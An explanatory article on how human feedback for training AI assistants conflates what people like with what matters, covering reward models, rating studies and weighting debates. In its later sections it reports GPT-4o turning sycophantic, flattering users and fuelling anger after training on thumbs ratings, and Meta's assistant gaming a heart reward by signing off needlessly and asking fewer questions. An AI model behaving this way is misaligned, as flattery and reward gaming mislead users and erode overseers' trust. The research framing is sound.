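# How feedback for training AI assistants records what people endorse and what they judge important

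## Endorsing an answer and judging it important

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that have learned from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. Companies then train these models further on feedback from people, who give answers a thumbs-up or a rating, or pick the better of two. Developers use this feedback to work out which kinds of answer to encourage. A person giving feedback may be endorsing an answer, which means judging it favourably, or may be judging it important. What people like often differs from what matters, yet most feedback forms have room for only one judgement.

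### How people's judgements train an assistant

A language model is a poor assistant after only its first stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no further training, named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and 2009 beginning on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

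The standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, has three steps. Developers first train the language model on example questions with good answers, so that it learns to reply. They then collect people's judgements, usually choices between two answers to the same prompt, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. (The formula used for this, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person picks one answer over the other.) In the last step, the assistant answers a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers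 more likely. The reward model stands in for the people whose choices it was trained on, because nobody could judge so many answers by hand.

Developers vary this recipe. Some skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the choices. Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of a longer process, which also includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers also replace some human feedback with feedback from AI models, and they can combine several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the questions behind the company's reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI also has to decide how much weight to give each signal.

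Human feedback itself comes in many forms, most of which *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey still without peer review, sets out in a taxonomy. The main ones are:

- With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a user marks a single answer as good or bad.
- In a pairwise comparison, a rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt.
- In a ranking, a rater puts several answers in order.
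- In a graded comparison, a rater also states how much better the preferred answer is.
- With a rating, a rater gives one answer a score, for instance from 1 to 5.
- In a multi-aspect rating, a rater scores qualities such as accuracy and clarity separately, sometimes with the help of a rubric, a list of criteria that may carry points.
- In a comment, a person explains in words what is good or bad about an answer.
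- With an edit, a person rewrites the answer as it should have been.
- Implicit feedback comes from behaviour, as when a user asks the same question again.
- In two-axis voting, which some online platforms use, people cast one vote for agreement and another for the value of a contribution.

### Liking an answer and thinking it matters

Endorsement covers at least three attitudes: liking an answer, agreeing with it and approving of it. Someone who shows an assistant their business plan may like a reply full of praise without believing it, or hate reading that the plan will lose money but agree. If they ask for a competitor's home address and the assistant refuses, they may be annoyed but still approve, because they would want the same refusal if somebody asked for theirs. A thumbs-up could stand for any of these attitudes.

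Judging that something matters is different from endorsing it. Kahane argues in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* that important things merit attention and concern in proportion to the difference they make for good or ill. One of his examples is a slip of the tongue that offends a potential client. The slip may be less bad in itself than a headache, but its effects can make it far more important. Importance also depends on the setting, since a slip that wrecks a career may still not be newsworthy. Lovett and Riedener similarly define a thing's importance as how much it is fitting to care about it. They write that Formula One isn't very important, and a devoted fan could agree and still enjoy watching it.

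Psychologists make a related distinction when they measure people's views. *Balancing novelty and familiarity*, a study of values in tourism, explains that researchers assess a general attitude mainly by its valence (favourable or unfavourable) and its extremity, but assess a personal value by its importance to the person who holds it. Someone can have an extreme attitude towards something they consider unimportant, such as a typeface they detest.

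Endorsement and importance therefore give four combinations, all of which can turn up in an ordinary week of chats with an assistant.

| | Important | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| **Welcome** | The assistant notices that the user's spreadsheet counts one salary twice, the day before they apply for a mortgage. | The assistant makes a pleasant joke about the user's cat. |
| **Unwelcome** | The user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant warns that the two together can cause serious bleeding. | The user asks about one spreadsheet formula and gets a dull paragraph on the history of spreadsheets. |

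If the user votes on feeling alone, both answers in the top row get a thumbs-up and both in the bottom row get a thumbs-down. A developer who reads the votes cannot tell the mortgage correction from the joke, or the bleeding warning from the history lesson. Another user might give the warning a thumbs-up out of gratitude. Once some people vote on what they like and others on what matters, the total conflates the two judgements, and nobody can recover either one from it.

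### Three senses of "important"

The word "important" can itself refer to three different things in a discussion of feedback.

Item importance is the judgement that an item, such as an answer or part of one, deserves attention, whether or not one likes it or agrees with it. The bleeding warning deserves attention, unlike the joke about the cat. People can get this judgement wrong. A user who has never heard that ibuprofen and warfarin interact may think the warning is needlessly cautious, so their answer to "Was this important?" would record only what they believed at the time.

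Criterion weight is how much one quality, such as accuracy or warmth, counts in an overall judgement. When a user wants help with a letter to a friend whose father has died, warmth counts for a great deal. When the same user asks how much of a medicine to take, accuracy counts for nearly everything. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) puts this into mathematical form with two lists of numbers for each comparison: the qualities that enter into it, *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, and a weight for each, *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative. Both lists depend on the prompt and on the two answers in question, and ideally the weights are close to 1 for the qualities that decide the matter and close to 0 for the irrelevant ones. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

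overall score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

An answer that earns 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 2 for warmth scores 8.3 overall if accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and warmth a weight of 0.1. If the weights are swapped, the same answer scores 2.7.

Surveys sometimes ask people directly how important a quality is to them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which people answered questions about their priorities before they chatted with AI models. Each item began "It is important that an AI language model" and named a quality, such as giving factual and informative responses. Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100. These items measure the weight people give to a quality in general, so a rating of 95 for factual accuracy does not show whether the person thinks any particular answer deserves attention.

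The stakes of a case are how much it matters to get it right, compared with other cases. In one chat, the better of two answers tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, and the worse one suggests lying down. In another, the better answer spells "accommodation" correctly and the worse one misspells it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, similarly contrast a dangerous error in medical advice with a matter of spelling and style, and point out that a record of choices counts each improvement as one "win". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, had already asked whether training treats instructions about healthcare the same as choices about food.

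Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Suppose two versions of the bleeding warning are equally accurate and clear, but one is a few words longer. Item importance is high because the warning deserves the user's full attention, but it hardly matters which version the user gets, so the stakes are low. Now suppose a user asks the assistant to alphabetize their list of medicines. A correct list contains nothing new and needs only a glance, so item importance is low, but the stakes are high because a misplaced decimal point could lead to an overdose. Accuracy has most of the weight in that task, and it has just as much in a pub quiz, where the stakes are trivial. The letter to the bereaved friend may also have high stakes, for the friendship, but warmth has more of the weight there.

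### What goes missing in training

Reinforcement learning trains an assistant to raise a score, so developers can use it to train only towards what that score records. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes human feedback as partial observations of an underlying utility function, a measure of how good the model's behaviour really is. In Lambert's view, the reward model at best compresses a reward with many dimensions into a single number.

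Suppose developers compare two versions of an assistant on ten questions. The second version is slightly more charming on nine of them but leaves out the bleeding warning on the tenth. If people vote for whichever answer they like, the second version wins all ten, and the tally does not record item importance. If they instead recognise that the warning matters and choose the first version on that question, the second still wins nine to one because each choice counts once. This tally does not record the stakes, even though every rater judged every pair sensibly.

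Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The assistant became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout. In its early assessment, the company said that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. Because OpenAI made the changes together, it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

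The judgement of what matters can also come from developers. Lambert and colleagues note that paid raters generally work from detailed instructions about what to prioritise. A rater told to put safety before tone may well approve of a warning that a user would mark down. Developers can also add a separate reward signal for safety and give it more weight. This may be sensible, but the result is then weak evidence of what users themselves consider important.

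A record of what people judge important also could not replace a record of what they endorse. A life-saving warning and a dangerous falsehood both deserve attention, so a developer who knew only that both were important would not know which to encourage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly concludes that importance labels, with which people mark the parts of a situation that matter for a task, can supplement another kind of feedback but cannot train a reward model by themselves.

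Recording only which answer people prefer does no harm if they always prefer the more important one. The order of preference would then match the order of importance, and a second question would waste the raters' time. Arithmetic homework comes close to this, since the correct answer is both what the pupil wants and what matters. Working out how much more important one answer is would also require a known rule for converting degrees of liking into degrees of importance. But high average agreement between liking and importance can hide a dangerous exception. The two could agree in ninety-nine chats out of a hundred and differ only over the bleeding warning.

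Some evidence supports simple feedback. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyzes HelpSteer3, a dataset with choices, scores and written comments. Plain choices carried most of the information needed to recover the raters' combined preference, and the scores and comments added only modestly. But a combined preference is a form of endorsement, so the analysis does not show how well the same choices would recover what raters judge important.

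## What a single approval score records

A thumbs-up, a heart or a score of 4 out of 5 combines several judgements. Someone who reads an assistant's answer may notice how accurate, warm and long it is, and may care about some of these qualities more than others. In a simple model, the score is a weighted sum of how good the answer *seems* to that person on each quality. This model helps show that a single score hides how the person judged each quality and how much each one mattered to them. People don't literally do this arithmetic, though, and a weighted sum leaves out cases where one flaw ruins an otherwise good answer.

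### Two people with the same score

Suppose Ana and Ben read the same answer about a rash, and both rate it 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Weight of accuracy | Perceived accuracy | Weight of warmth | Perceived warmth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.56 + 0.04 = 0.60 |
| **Ben** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.04 + 0.56 = 0.60 |

Ana cares mainly about accuracy and finds the answer fairly accurate but cold. Ben cares mainly about warmth and finds the answer kind but mostly wrong. The developer sees a score of 0.60 from each of them. At least one rater has misjudged the answer's accuracy, and the developer cannot tell from the scores who did.

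The developer could learn more by having Ana and Ben rate different versions of the answer. Suppose a second version seems 0.3 more accurate to both of them and is otherwise identical. Ana's score rises by 0.24 and Ben's by only 0.06. Dividing each rise by 0.3 gives the weight each puts on accuracy, 0.8 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. The developer would still not know how accurate or warm Ana found the original answer, because with her weights she would also have given 0.60 to an answer that seemed 0.75 accurate and not warm at all.

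Separate questions about each quality would fill that gap. Suppose only accuracy and warmth matter to Ana, and her weights add up to 1. If she rates the answer 0.7 for accuracy and 0.2 for warmth, only a weight of 0.8 on accuracy produces her approval score of 0.60. With five qualities, the developer would need at least four rated answers from each person, and many more in practice because people's ratings fluctuate. The qualities also have to vary independently, because if every accurate answer in the set is also warm, no number of ratings can separate the two weights.

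A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records even less than a score, since it shows only whether the answer was good enough for that person. If Ana gives a thumbs-up to anything above 0.5, she gives the same vote to an answer she would score 0.60 and one she would score 0.95. Neither the vote nor the score records the stakes, which are not part of the sum.

### Errors that overall ratings under-count

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how much different kinds of error affect people's overall ratings of a text. They gathered 900 texts that summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake or a refusal to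 answer a reasonable request. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used Lasso regression to predict the ratings from the errors. This method drops errors that add little to the prediction, and the weight it gives each error estimates how far the overall rating falls when that error is present.

Six of the ten kinds of error had some weight in the score, and refusals had the most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the prompt) had much less. The other four, which included harmful content, were too rare in these texts for the study to show whether raters cared about them.

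The low weight for factual errors could mean that raters care little about facts or that they fail to notice mistakes. A second experiment suggests that they often miss mistakes. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively, and collected 1,500 new texts. Crowdworkers looked for errors again, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. The table shows how many texts each group thought contained factual errors, excluding refusals.

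| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate in ordinary texts and less than a tenth in assertive ones, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The people who gave overall ratings were told only to imagine how happy they would be with the response. Assertive texts also tended to get higher overall ratings (a correlation of 0.68), although the researchers point out that good answers may seem more assertive.

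In the weighted sum, assertive writing raises perceived accuracy without raising actual accuracy. Caring a great deal about accuracy could therefore lead someone like Ana to reward a confident mistake. Getting the criterion weights right would not fix this. The same problem makes the first experiment harder to interpret. Its regression used the errors that crowdworkers spotted, so the low weight for factual errors doesn't tell us how much raters would have cared about the ones they missed. The researchers' own error counts may not be neutral either, since they knew the experiment's purpose.

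Asking about errors separately did not make the judgements independent. As a check, the researchers included some answers that the same models had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant should not have made these answers less true, but crowdworkers still marked them down for factual errors and for contradicting themselves. This looks like a halo effect, in which a general impression affects ratings of separate qualities, and anyone who collects separate scores needs to test for it.

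Asking crowdworkers to look for errors also changed their overall ratings. In almost every case, their ratings tracked the errors more closely than the other group's did. So the weights that researchers recover from ratings depend partly on what raters have just been thinking about.

### Seven questions about approval

A form with several questions can still measure mostly one attitude. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how people in the United States judge AI answers on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. They wanted to find answers with equally high approval from both sides of an issue. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues, read one AI answer on each, and rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer.

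Five statements were about the answer: it summarised the issue well, it was fair, it was biased against the participant's view, it included that view, and the participant approved of it. The other two were about the AI model: the participant could trust it and would use it again. The study's main results use only the scores for "I approve of this AI response". The researchers averaged the scores for all seven statements to find written comments from people who clearly liked or disliked an answer.

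Stray and colleagues report moderate to strong positive correlations among all seven statements, after reversing the scoring of the statement about bias. They conclude that the statements reflect a single underlying attitude, as earlier research found for judgements of news credibility. If so, one question may be enough for many purposes.

But people approved more of an answer that argued their own side than of a balanced answer, even though they rated the balanced answer almost as fair. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average approval was about 0.75 for the answer that argued their side and just under 0.70 for the balanced one. Their agreement that the answer was fair was no more than 2% lower on average for the balanced answer. A strong correlation between approval and fairness ratings across all the answers can hide this difference, because most people will disapprove of an argument for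 the opposing side and also call it unfair.

The written comments show that people can give high scores for different reasons. Among people who liked a one-sided answer, 36% praised it for agreeing with them and 14% for being balanced. Among those who liked a balanced answer, 10% praised it for agreeing with them and 66% for being balanced. An AI model sorted the comments, so the percentages are approximate. None of the seven statements was about whether the answer deserved attention, so the correlations cannot show how closely approval follows item importance.

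### Multiplying satisfaction by importance

If a rating does not record importance, one remedy is to ask about importance too and weight the rating by it. Researchers who study quality of life and job satisfaction have argued about this weighting for decades. Many of their questionnaires ask people how satisfied they are with areas such as health, family and work, and how important each area is to them. The researchers then multiply each satisfaction rating by its importance rating and add up the results.

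The central objection is that satisfaction may already include importance. In 1969 the psychologist Edwin Locke proposed the range-of-affect hypothesis, which holds that satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they want, and that the gap has a larger effect the more important the thing is to them. Suppose two employees both fall 2 points short of the pay they want, and pay has an importance of 3 for one and 1 for the other. In a simple version of Locke's hypothesis, their dissatisfaction is 6 and 2. A researcher who multiplies by importance again gets 18 and 2, which turns a threefold difference into a ninefold one.

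Locke was writing about features of a job, such as freedom and the chance of promotion. *Use and misuse of Locke's range-of-affect hypothesis in subjective well-being research* (2024) describes how other researchers extended the idea to areas of life such as health and family. Wu and Yao (2007), in *Importance has been considered in satisfaction evaluation*, tested the hypothesis with an experiment and, as their title indicates, concluded that Locke was right.

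Trauer and Mackinnon (2001), in *Why are We Weighting?*, had already called multiplied scores "undesirable and unnecessary". They considered them unnecessary because questionnaires generally cover only areas of life that matter to almost everyone, and undesirable partly because the results depend on how researchers number the importance scale. Suppose one person rates their satisfaction with health and work both at 4, and the importance of each at 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their total is 8. Another person rates their satisfaction with both at 3, and the importance of health at 1 and work at 2, for a total of 9. If the researchers number the same importance scale from 1 to 5 instead, the totals become 16 and 15, and the first person has the higher total.

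Rohrer and Schmukle (2018) add in *Individual Importance Weighting of Domain Satisfaction Ratings does Not Increase Validity* that people report both satisfaction and importance imperfectly, so multiplying the two ratings may compound the errors. They tested the method on 5,049 adults in the United States, many more than in most earlier studies. Participants rated their satisfaction with ten areas of life, the importance of each area, and their satisfaction with life overall. Weighting by each person's own importance ratings did not improve the prediction of overall life satisfaction. Using one set of weights for everyone, with more weight on family than on housing, improved it slightly.

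One reason may be that the importance ratings hardly varied. About 72% of participants called their family life extremely important, and fewer than 1% chose either of the two lowest options. The sample also left out anyone who said that an area, such as work or religious faith, did not apply to them. Even so, importance and satisfaction correlated only at between 0.21 and 0.45 in nine of the ten areas. For finances the correlation was almost zero, so people who cared a lot about financial security were about as satisfied with their finances as people who cared less.

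*The Ugandan Youth Quality of Life index* offers weak support for weighting by importance. Models that included importance fitted the data better for living conditions, social relationships and personal independence. But the fit already differed before the researchers added any predictors, which suggests that the models were predicting scores calculated in different ways.

### What the objection means for AI feedback

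Locke's objection also applies to some questions about AI answers. If users say how *satisfied* they are with an answer's accuracy, their replies may already reflect how much accuracy matters to them, and multiplying by a criterion weight could count that twice. Double counting is less likely if they say how accurate the answer *is*. An overall rating such as Ana's 0.60 already includes the weight she gives to accuracy, so multiplying it by 0.8 produces 0.48, a number with no useful meaning.

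The double-counting objection is weaker for stakes. A user who learns how to spell a word and a user who learns to call an ambulance can each give only one thumbs-up. Giving the second vote more weight in training would add information about how much the answer mattered, which the thumbs-up did not record. Some double counting could still occur if people were more likely to vote when an answer mattered, because important answers would then already have more votes.

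Ratings of item importance should also vary much more in AI feedback than in life satisfaction questionnaires, because questionnaire designers choose areas of life that matter to nearly everybody, while people ask assistants about everything from cat jokes to drug interactions. People could still call almost everything important when asked general questions about criteria, such as those in PRISM.

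The ratings also differ in purpose. Rohrer and Schmukle tested whether importance ratings helped predict overall satisfaction, which is itself a form of endorsement. If importance ratings do not improve that prediction, a developer who only wants to know what users will like may not need to collect them. But that would not make them unnecessary for deciding which warnings deserve attention, because a user may dislike a warning they badly need.

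Researchers could test Locke's idea on AI feedback by asking people how much accuracy matters to them, showing them answers of varying accuracy, and checking whether ratings fall further among those who care more. They would also need to record how accurate each answer seemed to the rater, since people may miss mistakes. *Examining the appropriateness of importance weighting on satisfaction score from range-of-affect hypothesis* used similar data on quality of life from 332 students in Taiwan, who reported their satisfaction with 12 areas of life, the importance of each, and the gap between what they had and what they wanted.

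### Training an assistant on hearts

Companies also train assistants on users' approval without asking those users any further questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a message. They argue that paid raters who follow guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. They chose hearts partly because users who gave them were more likely to be active in their second week. Thumbs-ups also predicted this, but less strongly.

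Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. The researchers built a dataset of a million examples, 10% of which had a heart, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user would love a given response. The training data labelled every response as loved (1) or not loved (0). A zero could therefore mean that the user disliked the response, thought it was fine, or never considered reacting. A heart was ambiguous too, since people often used one to end a conversation warmly.

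The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts that Meta measured among users. Han and colleagues then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight of the Love reward. All three also had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3. Meta tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

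| | No Love reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight of the Love reward** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Hearts per million messages (approximate)** | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| **Helpfulness score** | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| **Safety violations in offline tests** | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| **Responses containing "bye"** | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version received 28% more hearts, or roughly 280 more per million messages, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, compared with 4% for the moderate version. That score came from a second reward model, which Meta had trained on the choices of paid raters. One measure of endorsement therefore rose while another fell, which does not by itself prove that users got worse help.

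The change in behaviour is easier to interpret. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and the assistant began to say goodbye for no reason. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, the aggressive version kept wishing them well and signing off. Both versions with the Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without it. When a user said they were having a bad day, the ordinary response asked what was on their mind, while a response that the reward model scored highly offered encouragement and a list of resources without asking.

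The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style, and warned against using it alone to decide whether to release a model. Approval was also a weak guide to factual accuracy in Hosking and colleagues' experiments, but here the feedback came from a chatbot's own users.

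### Thumbs data and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o also drew on approval from ordinary users, through a new reward signal based on thumbs ratings. In the same update, OpenAI changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, and that user memory could sometimes make sycophancy worse. It still considers thumbs data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

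OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

Those signals came from metrics such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI was therefore checking the update partly with the same kind of feedback it had used in training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the trial. The expert testers could notice a problem because they were not just counting approval.

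OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people come to regret taking flattering advice. But lasting satisfaction is still a form of endorsement, and someone may never find out that an answer they liked left out a warning. Meta had chosen hearts partly because they were linked to continued use, but its assistant still began ending conversations too early.

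In its fuller account a few days later, OpenAI said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to the judgement of people who try out a model before launch.

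## What a choice between two answers records

Picking the better of two answers is easier than scoring either one, since the rater doesn't have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) notes that comparisons are often easier to collect and more reliable than numerical scores. But a choice records which answer the rater prefers, not by how much. A reward model trained on choices still produces scores with gaps of different sizes, and those gaps affect how the assistant behaves.

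### From one choice to a score

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take in a day. Answer A gives the usual limit of 4 grams, and answer B gives 40 grams. A rater picks A, and the developer stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

The reward model then scores both answers. Its scores are close to arbitrary early in training, so it might give A 0.2 and B 1.2. The Bradley-Terry model converts the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that the rater picks A:

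P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores, and exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. In this example the gap is −1, so the reward model predicts only a 27% chance that the rater picks A. The training loss measures how badly the prediction fitted the actual choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

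The learning algorithm adjusts the reward model to lower the loss, which widens the gap in A's favour. The steeper the loss, the larger the adjustment, and the steepness equals 1 minus the predicted probability.

| Gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

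The push is strongest when the reward model predicts the choice badly, and it does not depend on what would happen to a user who followed the worse answer. If another rater picks the answer that spells "accommodation" correctly, and the gap in scores is also −1, the loss and the push are the same as in the overdose case.

A choice between two answers does not show whether both were excellent or both were useless, because adding 10 to both scores changes neither the gap between them nor the loss. It also shows little about how much weight the person gives each criterion. If one answer seems 0.3 more accurate and the other 0.3 warmer, anyone who cares only about those two qualities and gives accuracy more than half the weight will pick the first, whether that weight is 0.51 or 0.99.

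### Different priorities, identical choices

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that relies only on such choices can always find the model a developer would most want. Their proof needs only two models and two prompts, and works like this:

1. The two models differ only in how they answer a medical question and a spelling question. Model 1 gives the better medical answer, and Model 2 gives the better spelling answer.
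2. One possible developer cares more about the medical question and wants Model 1. Another cares more about the spelling question and wants Model 2.
3. Both developers agree about which answer to each question is better. If they compare answers one prompt at a time, they produce identical data.
4. A training method that receives identical data returns the same model, which is the wrong one for one of the developers.

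Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the two developers would agree on every one.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate the problem with three prompts. Model B wins two of them with small improvements worth 0.2 each. Model A wins the third by fixing a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100. Model B has more wins, but Model A is better overall by 99.6. If the correction had been worth only 0.3, Model B would have been better by 0.1, but the choices would have been the same because they don't record how much each win was worth.

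The developer needs the differences in value between answers to be on a common scale across prompts, but does not need to know how good each answer is in absolute terms. Whitfill and Slocum show that adding a constant to the value of every answer to one prompt leaves the ranking of models unchanged.

### How often an answer wins

The Bradley-Terry model uses repeated choices to supply the missing scale, treating a preference as stronger if 98 out of 100 raters pick the same answer than if 55 do. With enough comparisons of the same pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of raters who picked each answer. A 98% share gives a gap between the two answers' scores of ln(98/2), or about 3.9, and a 55% share gives a gap of about 0.2.

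These gaps measure how reliably people prefer one answer to another, which can be very different from how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum note that nearly everyone would pick the better answer whether it corrected an obvious typo or dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign both improvements the same gap.

The opposite can happen when raters fail to notice a serious mistake, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers often did. If raters did not know the safe dose of paracetamol, they might split evenly between an answer that gives it as 4 grams and one that gives it as 40, and the learned gap between the two answers would be zero.

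Developers usually can't measure these shares directly because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any given pair.

The gap between two answers' scores affects how often the assistant gives each one. Developers usually train the assistant to earn high scores while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version that Koriyama and Liang describe, the ideal probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the original model gave two answers equally often, a gap of 3.9 would make the better one about 49 times as likely as the worse one. The assistant would still give the worse answer about 2% of the time, whether the mistake in it was a typo or an overdose. Reducing the penalty would make both mistakes rarer, but the overdose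 would still be as common as the typo.

### When the order is enough

Whitfill and Slocum's result depends on a conflict between prompts, where improving the answer to one makes the answer to another worse. If one of the available models gives the best answer to every prompt, the developer can identify it from how the answers to each prompt rank, without knowing how much each prompt counts.

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether such conflicts occur in practice by tracking the loss on 100 validation prompts during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains an assistant on choices without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that training makes trade-offs between prompts without any information about which trade-offs are worthwhile.

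This is suggestive, but a loss can rise for other reasons. The recorded choice may have been a mistake, or the model may have learned a pattern that did not carry over to that prompt. A higher loss means the model moved away from the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, but its own answers may not have got worse. To show that the conflict was unavoidable, the researchers would have needed evidence that no available model could improve on all 100 prompts.

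Even with a single prompt, knowing the order of the possible outcomes from best to worst may not be enough to choose an answer if the outcome is uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a safe but mediocre action and a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. An assistant faces this choice when a user asks whether a wild mushroom is edible. It can guess, with a 95% chance of being right, or tell the user to ask an expert. Suppose a correct guess is worth 1, the referral 0.8 and a wrong guess 0. Guessing is then worth 0.95 on average, so it beats the referral. If a wrong guess is worth −100 instead, the order of the three outcomes is the same, but guessing averages about −4 and the referral is better.

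Whitfill and Slocum's result also covers only one person's priorities, since they treat the preferences as the developer's own and set aside the problem of combining different people's views. They show only that a method based on choices cannot find the best model in every case. Such a method may still succeed most of the time, particularly if the model that wins the most comparisons also tends to win the highest-stakes ones.

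### Strength of preference that choices reveal indirectly

Kaufmann and colleagues argue that reward models trained on choices learn something about strength of preference. In the Bradley-Terry model, people disagree with each other or contradict themselves more often when two answers are close in value. The loss rewards accurate probabilities, so training pushes the reward model to learn how large the gaps in value are.

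This can work even if each pair has only one rater, because neural networks tend to treat similar pairs alike. Suppose 1,000 raters each compare a different pair of replies, one formal and one casual, and 600 choose the formal reply. A reward model that has learned the general pattern will typically score the formal reply about 0.4 higher than the casual one. If 980 out of 1,000 prefer a reply that answers the question to one that changes the subject, the typical gap will be about 3.9. Each answer also has only one score, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, which helps the model estimate gaps for pairs that nobody has compared.

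Kaufmann and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which they knew every item's true value. They measured the correlation between the true and learned sizes of the gaps, where zero would mean the model had learned nothing about strength. The correlation for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model was clearly above zero in all their simulations. It was higher for their method, which adds a direct signal of strength such as agreement among raters.

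They also note that what a reward model learns this way about the strength of a preference may be weak or noisy, and that it depends on the quality of the data, the design of the model and whether the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold. When each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, so in principle the model could widen the gap forever. The gap stays finite partly because the network tends to treat similar pairs alike, not because of anything the rater did.

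Another limit is that raters normally compare answers of the same kind. If they compare poems only with poems and code only with code, their choices give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's. The same problem arises with correcting a wrong dose and correcting a spelling mistake, because no rater compares those two improvements. The Bradley-Terry model puts the two score gaps on one scale only by assuming that raters are equally consistent about both corrections. If raters spot misspellings more easily than wrong doses, the spelling correction will get the larger gap.

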